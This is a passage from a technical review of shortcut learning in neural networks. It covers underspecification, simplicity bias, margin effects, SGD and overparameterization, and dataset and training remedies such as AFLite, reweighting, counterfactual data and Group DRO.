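The measure is normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 when each determines the other. C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and views within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the normalized mutual information is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 and the normalized mutual information falls to 1/3. The view still identifies the dataset, but it leaves four possible tasks, so a policy can't succeed using the view alone. Overlap between the datasets, by contrast, makes the view a less certain sign of the dataset.

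In simulation, the researchers trained three kinds of policy on two datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and object positions. They then tested the policies with each dataset's camera angles paired with the other's object positions. More variety within the datasets or a smaller distance between them reduced reliance on the shortcut in nearly every comparison, except that a policy given no written instructions did not benefit from more object positions.

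Adding variety to the training data can make shortcut learning worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, so the angle now identified the individual task. One policy's success rate on the swapped test fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained extensively on robot data, to handle two objects with a real robot arm. One camera had filmed the first object and another had filmed the second. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Artificially generating the missing views, without new demonstrations, raised success to 55%.

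The result with the third object is more interesting because the new demonstrations never showed either original object from the other viewpoint. The policy apparently learned from the third object that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task, and applied this to the other two. If this holds more widely, a dataset need not contain every combination of cues. But the experiment was small, and no run added the same number of demonstrations without the overlap. Xing and colleagues also did not identify which correlations the policies trained on the full collection use.

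*When Listening Becomes Easier* likewise concludes that more data reduces shortcuts in robot policies only when it adds the relevant variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that constraining a policy's internal representation also helps. This is consistent with the underdetermination argument, because the training method adds an assumption that the data don't provide.

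### When the core cue is enough

The argument applies to every learner, not only to deep networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. A rat that has only met walls where colour and smell go together cannot know which one the experimenter has in mind. So we cannot conclude from the argument that networks are worse than other learners. If people avoid a shortcut that a network takes, it must be because of their assumptions or their wider experience.

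It also doesn't explain many of the shortcuts networks take. In the example with cows and camels, the best predictor used the background because shape was right only 90% of the time. If shape were always right, its log-odds weight would be infinite and the best predictor would ignore the background. Many real tasks are closer to the second case. The grammar of "The doctor paid the actor" determines who paid whom, and a sharp photograph of a cow usually shows enough of the cow to identify it.

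D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, separate two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, the predictor that does best on the training distribution has to use the spurious cue. Their example is skin-lesion photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge that the image doesn't otherwise show, so a predictor that ignored them would lose accuracy. In underspecification, many rules, including the intended one, tie for the best accuracy on an i.i.d. test, and nothing in the training procedure singles out the intended one.

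More data from the same source has different effects in these cases:

| Shape is right | Background is right | Best predictor in training | Effect of more data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | follows the background | none |
| 100% | 100% | either cue will do | none |
| 100% | 95% | follows the shape | more exceptions to the background rule |

The stars and moons belong in the second row. In the third row, unlimited data would favour the intended rule, but with a finite dataset a large network can follow the background and memorise the exceptions. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds seem to have done something like this, since they correctly classified the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set but did badly on new ones. The correlation alone doesn't force a shortcut here, so we also need to explain why training leads to the background rule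 with memorised exceptions.

#### What a random seed can change

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial parameters. A structural failure should appear in all the copies to about the same degree, whereas if the task is underspecified, copies that score equally well on the i.i.d. test may differ on other tests.

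Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They differed more on heavily pixelated versions of the images, where the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. These results show that networks can score alike on an i.i.d. test and still differ in important ways. They are only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because pixelation and a new camera do not isolate a spurious cue.

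D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how much more similar each copy rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". Across occupations, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in the job ranged from about 0.3 in some copies to 0.7 in others. The strength of the correlation had little to do with a copy's accuracy, so a copy did not need to rely strongly on gender to be accurate.

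The 100 copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS sentences with the subject and object swapped, they scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies that also differed in their pretraining, and found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between accuracy on MultiNLI and accuracy on HANS. A developer who picked the copy with the best i.i.d. score would learn almost nothing about which rule it uses.

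These failures cannot be purely structural, because they varied between copies. Chance does not fully explain them either, because even the best of the hundred copies was far from reliable on a distinction that any reader of English makes easily. Either so many rules fit MultiNLI about equally well that training rarely finds the intended one, or training favours other rules, for instance because gradient descent, the usual optimisation algorithm, tends towards simple cues.

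## Why networks prefer some cues to others

Networks often learn a shortcut even when the training data doesn't force them to. For example, a network may use the background to distinguish cows from camels when shape identifies every animal in the training set and the background matches the label in only 95% of the photographs. The Waterbirds and CelebA datasets are roughly like this, since a person can usually tell the label from the bird or the hair alone.

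Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that earlier explanations did not cover this case, because they assumed either that the core cue was noisy or that the spurious cue was as accurate as the core cue and simpler to compute.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that cue. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate across five bands of values, the boundary needs four.

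Researchers built datasets with 50 inputs, one simple and 49 banded, any of which was enough to determine the label. To find out which inputs a trained network used, they shuffled an input's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. When they shuffled the simple input, the network did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the banded inputs at once changed neither its answers nor its confidence, and the same was true with 249 banded inputs. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the banded ones.

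The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple input uninformative in 10% of examples, so that it could predict the label only 95% of the time. The banded inputs, now with seven bands each, still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still ignored them and scored 94.0% to 94.9% on new examples. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple input got wrong. This resembles the example of the cows and camels, and the bias lowered accuracy even on an i.i.d. test.

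Shah and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and a reduced version of the data, training puts far more weight on the simple input than on a banded one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for one-hidden-layer networks.

The claim that real spurious cues are simple is a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has counted the pieces in the boundary between grass and sand, for example. In the earlier experiments by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture when only one of them determined the label. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because GoogLeNet could also learn the vehicles when no easier cue was available.

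Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training but doesn't explain why a more accurate cue fails to take over later. It also can't explain why a network prefers one of two equally simple cues.

### How easily a network can extract a cue

How easily a network can use a cue can depend on more than the simplicity of the decision boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In a photo of an animal, the background may predict the label less well than the animal's shape but be more available because it covers more of the picture.

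The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, one per cue, and spread these numbers over 100 input values. The core cue was right 90% of the time. Multiplying a cue by an amplification factor made it larger in the input without making it more accurate. Even an ideal classifier may use two imperfect cues together, so the researchers defined shortcut bias as how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

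When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, networks relied on it too heavily, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The researchers repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as one of the two cues. When the circle had four times the area of the square, ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. Wolff and Wolff had found that size matters when features are equally informative, and in this test it outweighed a difference in reliability. The effect of size may help explain why backgrounds have so much influence.

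Hermann and colleagues also derive the difference between linear and nonlinear models mathematically. They approximate a very wide two-layer network with the neural tangent kernel, a simpler method, and assume that the data vary little around each class average. They conclude that nonlinear architectures inevitably produce shortcut bias. Such a calculation cannot support so strong a conclusion, though the experiments agree with it.

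A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside generated data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with this correlation.

### Large margins

The margin of an example is the model's score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the score is further from zero. For two classes, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

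ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

This never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins after the model has classified every example correctly. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin rule, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. ("Smallest" refers to the square root of the sum of squared weights.)

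Nagarajan and colleagues start with a cow-versus-camel task in which the correlation between background and label does no harm. The core cue is exactly +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but there are a few exceptions of each kind. Putting positive weight on the background raises the margin of the typical examples and lowers that of the exceptions by the same amount. The max-margin rule maximizes the smallest margin, so it gives the background no weight, however strong the correlation.

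Real core cues vary in strength, which changes the result. Suppose that the hardest typical cow, half hidden behind a fence, has a core value of only 0.2, while every one of the few cows on sand has a core value of at least 1. The camels mirror the cows. A rule that uses only the core cue then needs a weight of 5 to give the hidden cow a margin of 1. Compare a rule with weights of 1.67 on the core cue and 0.67 on the background:

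- hidden cow on grass: 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1
- clear cow on sand: 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1

These weights have a combined size of only 1.8, so this is the max-margin rule. A new cow on sand with a core value of 0.2 gets a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies it as a camel. The core-only rule would have classified it correctly.

This imbalance is likely whenever exceptions are rare, because a small group is less likely to include hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images of handwritten digits took larger weights, and they call the resulting difference between the groups a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit all examples, using only the core cue in both cases. With a background value of ±1, they prove that

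1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the background ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

#### Training that stops too soon

Even where the max-margin rule ignores the background, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach that rule. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to its cue's correlation with the label. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, its weight grows by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for every 1 added to the weight of a perfect core cue. Later steps correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's relative influence declines roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so its influence at t = 1,000 halves only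 by about t = 1,000,000.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the max-margin rule because it adds no harder examples, but the networks still relied more on the spurious cue. The experiment used a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

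Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear models on tasks like these do not rely on the spurious cue when neither kind of skew is present. They expect further causes of failure in deep networks and messier data.

#### A linear model with a perfect cue

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. A second, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, training accuracy was 100% and the loss was tiny, but the model did worse than guessing on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

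Because the shortcut is ten times as large, it needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same margin. The shortcut points to the wrong label in about 100 training examples, but the model can fit these exceptions by giving each noise input a weight that matches its random values in them. With many noise inputs, this raises the exceptions' margins a lot and disturbs the other examples only a little. Using the shortcut and the noise together takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect cue, but the noise is different in new examples, so the model misclassifies new exceptions.

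Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear models, which seems to contradict this. The probable reason is that their data contained no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions. Without such noise, amplification alone makes little difference, since a linear model can offset it with a smaller weight.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, fault networks for margins that are too small. In their data, a large-margin rule would have combined the simple and banded inputs, but the networks used only the simple one. A preference for large margins is therefore not harmful in every task. It favours a shortcut when a small weight on the shortcut produces a large margin.

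A rule based on a perfect core cue can give every example the same margin, while a shortcut gives typical examples larger margins than exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin becomes too large. They tried four versions, and all of them improved worst-group accuracy on every dataset. (CivilComments, the third one, consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious cue.)

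| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control, settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, settings chosen without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, settings chosen without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

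These gains are good evidence that the loss matters in deep networks as well as in the linear example. But each figure averages only two runs, and the cross-entropy results on CelebA varied considerably. Penalising large margins may also help for reasons that the linear theory doesn't cover.

### When larger models do worse on rare groups

Larger models might rely more on shortcuts because they have more spare capacity to memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

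For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 models with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on 1 to 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. In the main experiments, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups counted equally.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted loss, best small model | 74.4% | 73.4% |
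| Reweighted loss, models that fit every training example | below 40% | at most 57.6% |
| Ordinary ERM, any size | below 50% | about 56% |

Average accuracy improved with model size, but under reweighting, accuracy on the worst group fell. Under ordinary ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. These results therefore show that enlarging the model cancels the benefit of reweighting, not that it makes an ordinary network's shortcuts worse. Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples, so it has little effect once the model fits them almost perfectly. In the linear case, ERM with and without reweighting ends at the same max-margin rule.

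According to Sagawa and colleagues, networks prefer the cue that leaves them fewer examples to memorise. In their synthetic data, 300 of the 3,000 examples (10%) were exceptions to the spurious correlation. The spurious cue was nearly free of noise, so a network relying on it would have to memorise only those exceptions. The core cue was so noisy that even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving roughly 480 to memorise. Memorising takes large weights, so training favours the rule that requires less memorising, which here is the one based on the spurious cue.

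As the explanation predicts, larger models in the simulations did worse on rare groups only when the majority was large enough and the spurious cue was informative enough relative to the core cue. When all groups were the same size, the larger models did best. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal also reversed the trend on the real datasets, and the large CelebA model then reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group. Under reweighting, strong penalties on large weights reduced the harm from increasing model size, though the best model on CelebA was still a small one.

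In this account, the core cue is noisier than the spurious one, so it does not cover images in which the cow is perfectly visible. Puli and colleagues' linear model covers that case, and it also shows that a model can fail this way with fewer parameters than training examples. Their theorem requires enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions (training examples that contradict the shortcut), not to the size of the whole dataset. A model far too small to memorise its training set may therefore still be large enough to memorise the few exceptions.

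### Learning rates and random batches

Full gradient descent computes each step from all the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for deep networks, uses a small random batch instead, which adds noise to every step. Larger steps (a higher learning rate) and smaller batches both increase the effect of the noise.

*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) proves that SGD suppresses reliance on spurious cues in linear models, and that higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen this effect. Full gradient descent lacks this benefit and may increase reliance on the shortcut. The paper reports that the effect extends to deep networks on several benchmarks. Barsbey and colleagues (2025) had already linked large learning rates to robustness against spurious correlations.

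Puli and colleagues saw something similar on CelebA, where changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points. The best model had a loss of about 0.4 on both typical examples and exceptions. Their explanation is that large values of these settings make training too unstable for the margins to keep growing. This may be compatible with the batch-noise explanation, since noisy steps could help limit the margins.

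LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, every input is +1 or −1, and the label is positive if the first two inputs differ and negative if they match. Neither of these two inputs predicts the label alone. A third input agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are random. The authors train a network with one hidden layer using SGD, with fresh examples at every step.

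The proof tracks the weights during training. The third input correlates directly with the label, so its weights grow exponentially from the first steps. The weights for the core rule also grow, but from a much smaller start. Once the shortcut gives the typical examples large margins, their loss becomes small and contributes little to further learning, so the network barely learns the core rule. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn the core rule without the shortcut present.

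The two results are compatible because their comparisons and assumptions differ. Mirzaie and colleagues compare SGD with full gradient descent, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar compare how fast two cues develop under SGD. SGD could suppress a shortcut relative to full gradient descent and still learn it before the core cue. A linear model also cannot compute the XOR rule, so the linear theorem doesn't cover cases where the core cue is harder to represent than the shortcut.

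The batch sizes differ too. LaBonte and Muthukumar require very large batches and a small learning rate to keep random fluctuations negligible. SGD then behaves much like full gradient descent, with almost none of the noise that Mirzaie and colleagues credit with the benefit. The XOR theorem therefore does not show what would happen with small batches and high learning rates.

It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a larger, constant share, simulations with 100 inputs had a different outcome: the shortcut's weights grew, then shrank, and several hidden units picked up the core rule after about 500 steps. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the core rule grows at a rate of

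2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions but only 0.09 when 1% are, so the wait is much longer when exceptions are rarer. The network kept the shortcut afterwards. Separate groups of units carried the two cues. Last-layer retraining, which reweights features the network already has, depends on this separation.

Training noise doesn't always get networks to use the core cue. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which a simple input was a noisy predictor of the label and banded inputs were perfect predictors. No combination of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay they tried made the networks use the banded inputs. They don't claim that no setting could, but it seems harder to get networks to use a core cue this way when it requires a complicated boundary than when it is merely smaller in the input.

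### How much is due to training

Whether better optimisation would remove a shortcut depends on how well the core cue predicts the label. When the core cue is noisy, even a better optimiser would use the spurious cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which some reliance on the spurious cue lowers the error on data like the training data. Changing the training procedure can then reduce the shortcut only by giving up some i.i.d. accuracy.

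When the core cue predicts the label perfectly and the data include exceptions to the shortcut, the intended rule fits the data better. The shortcut is useful only because it correlates with the label, but a network's reliance on it comes from applying a particular training procedure to limited data. The CelebA results suggest that the training procedure can have a large effect. With the same loss and training images, a different choice of settings raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%, and the best margin-control loss raised it to 82.8%. Part of this gain depends on using group labels to choose the settings, which adds information about the shortcut. These experiments don't show how much of the remaining error comes from training, from the scarcity of blond men or from the difficulty of their photographs.

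If the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the stars and moons, the training procedure alone determines which rule the network learns. Simplicity bias favors whichever cue is simpler, so it can produce a shortcut in one such task and the intended rule in another.

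## Whether better datasets or training methods remove shortcuts

Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 rely on shape, and adding HANS-style sentences to MultiNLI stopped BERT from relying on word overlap. These earlier results suggest that shortcuts are a fault of datasets and that better data would fix them, but in both cases the researchers already knew the spurious cue and made data in which it no longer predicted the label. Developers rarely know every spurious cue in their data, so a harder test is whether a general procedure can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified.

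### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes the examples that a simple model finds too easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to the SNLI corpus in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, set that part aside, and use the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
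2. Split the examples at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often these predictions were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and repeat, until no score exceeds a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Filtering cut SNLI from about 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the full set, the filtered set, and a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. The table shows accuracy on the HANS sentences where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

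| Training data | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 examples | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model did better when trained on the filtered data than on the full data, with a third of the examples, and much better than when trained on the random subset, so the choice of examples matters. But even with the filtered data, it did worse than guessing on two of the three kinds of sentence. On seven other out-of-distribution tests, its accuracy ranged from 2.7 percentage points lower to 2.1 points higher than with the full data. AFLite weakened some shortcuts without making the model much better at inference in general.

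When Le Bras and colleagues filtered the test set as well, the model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. They conclude that scores on the original benchmark are inflated. However, the method itself causes part of the drop, because the filter removes the examples that a RoBERTa-based classifier classifies correctly with ease.

An example can also be easy without containing an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" does follow from "dog", so deleting easy entailments may remove what a model needs to learn this. Deletion can also create new cues. If the contradictions that contain "no" were deleted, the word would then indicate that an example is not a contradiction. AFLite retrains its classifiers in every round, so it should detect such a cue, but it can only respond by deleting more examples.

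### Reweighting instead of deleting

Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artifacts across the labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, did this by keeping every example and changing how much it counts. They used BERT to estimate P(y|h), the probability of the correct label y given only the hypothesis h, and gave each example the weight

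w = 1 / P(y|h)

If the right label has a 90% probability given the hypothesis alone, the example counts about 1.1 times in training. If the probability is 10%, the example counts 10 times. Under certain assumptions about how the bias arose, training with exact weights is equivalent to training on data in which the hypothesis alone carries no information about the label.

Exact weights are hard to estimate because a small error in a probability near zero changes the weight greatly. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 1 / ((1 − ε)P(y|h) + ε). With ε = 0.01, an example whose label has a probability of 0.1% given the hypothesis gets a weight of 91 instead of 1,000. At the settings below, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did little better than guessing. "Hard" examples are those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

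| Test of the DIIN model | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, reweighted | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of the same corpus | 87.0% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Hard examples of the same corpus | 73.8% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 62.2% |
| SICK | 52.1% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| JOCI | 45.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 48.6% |

Lower accuracy on the original test sets is expected, since the artifacts help there. The four-point drop on the hard MultiNLI examples is stronger evidence against the method, because removing the shortcut should have improved accuracy on them. Perhaps a few heavily weighted examples dominated training, so the model learned less from the rest. The only large gain was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, whose artifacts tend to indicate the wrong label on JOCI.

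### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and leave a useful dataset. They begin with four short film reviews:

- "very good" (favourable)
- "very bad" (unfavourable)
- "not good" (unfavourable)
- "not bad" (favourable)

If every word in a sentiment dataset occurs equally often with both labels, single words don't predict the label. But a model can still memorise word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means favourable, it will misjudge "not very good". To prevent this, we would have to balance pairs as well, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, a model can't learn to predict the labels from the dataset at all.

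The paper uses the XOR task to illustrate the danger of balancing a dataset. Only the pair of inputs predicts the label in this task, so balancing the pairs removes the signal. The paper's worked table doesn't fully demonstrate this, because it balances the pairs by adding rows with an extra symbol and a reversed label. A model could still learn the rule from the symbol and the two inputs together. But the general argument doesn't depend on the table, since balancing the complete inputs must remove all information about the label.

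Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that we shouldn't want a fully balanced dataset. Much of language depends on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer context and let them abstain or ask when the context isn't enough.

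The argument rules out only the goal of removing *all* such correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some and improves generalization. They also describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models then solve the filtered datasets. For example, accuracy on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%. They attribute such gains to subtler spurious correlations, but we can't tell from an i.i.d. score whether the newer models found such correlations or understood the sentences better.

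### Examples that fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) changed how people wrote the dataset instead of repairing a finished one. A writer received a premise and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's prediction immediately and could keep trying. Other people then checked the labels of the examples the model misclassified. The researchers ran three rounds of this, each with a stronger model.

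Adding these examples to the training data improved results on several existing NLI benchmarks. A classifier without access to the premise did much worse on the new data than on SNLI. Filtering and adversarial collection can work together. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round's data. Replacing the original SNLI with the filtered version raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third.

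But writers still know the label before they write, which is how the artifacts in SNLI arose. The procedure discourages only the cues that the current model uses, and it may reverse them. If the model answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not", a writer who needs an entailment can fool it by using "not", and the word may become a sign of entailment. Several rounds with different models reduce this risk but don't remove it.

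Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial data collection helps in general. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, they randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions or questions that fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of out-of-distribution tests, so collecting questions that fool one model is a poor substitute for collecting questions that cover the task.

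### Minimally edited pairs

Balancing can also use pairs of examples. VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, matches each question with two similar images that have different answers, so the question alone no longer reveals the answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) created similar pairs of texts for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* by asking workers to edit a film review or an NLI sentence just enough to change its label.

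Suppose an editor makes a favourable review of a horror film unfavourable by changing "gripping" to "dull". "Horror" now occurs once with each label, so within the pair it doesn't predict the sentiment. The editor needs to know what the label means, but not that "horror" was a spurious cue, which gives edited pairs an advantage over methods that require a list of such cues.

Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and were less sensitive to irrelevant words, such as the names of film genres. But the edited test texts came from the same procedure as the edited training texts, so this result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would do on other data.

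In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested other data and found no benefit. Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a model can learn to rely on the words they usually change. It can then neglect other cues that help determine the label, because these stay the same within each pair and look uninformative. If editors mostly create contradictions by inserting "not", the pairs can even strengthen the existing correlation between negation and contradiction.

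### Data written by language models

In natural language inference, classifiers that see only the hypothesis can predict its label even more often when a language model wrote it than when a crowd worker did. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) report results for each language model, using both a simple word-based classifier and BERT, in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*.

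| Author of the hypotheses | BERT without the premise | Word-based classifier without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% |

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so wrong labels don't explain GPT-4's figure. GPT-4's examples were accurate but too similar to each other.

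The artifacts in GPT-4's hypotheses also resemble those in the hypotheses crowd workers wrote. BERT trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new ones from the crowd workers. Adding such data to SNLI to dilute its artifacts might therefore strengthen them. GPT-4's outputs were unfiltered, and the researchers did not test whether more varied instructions would help.

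### Minimising the worst group's loss

Training methods take the dataset as given and change what the network learns from it. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) ]

The sum covers the n_g training examples in group g, such as waterbirds on land. In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups but increases the weight of groups with a high loss. The network generalizes worse on small groups, so a variant adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where the developer chooses C. This addition is ten times as large for a group of 10 images as for a group of 1,000.

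Group DRO does little if the network can memorise its training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to improve in the worst group. With standard settings, it scored 41.1% on blond men in CelebA, the same as ERM. Adding a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. The penalty was not enough by itself. On Waterbirds, ERM with the penalty scored 21.3%, whereas Group DRO with the penalty scored 84.6%.

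Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by training a first network briefly, collecting the training examples it gets wrong, and training a second network with those examples counted many times. If the first network learned the shortcut, its errors will mostly be exceptions to the spurious correlation. The errors may also include blurred or mislabelled images, which the method can't separate from the exceptions.

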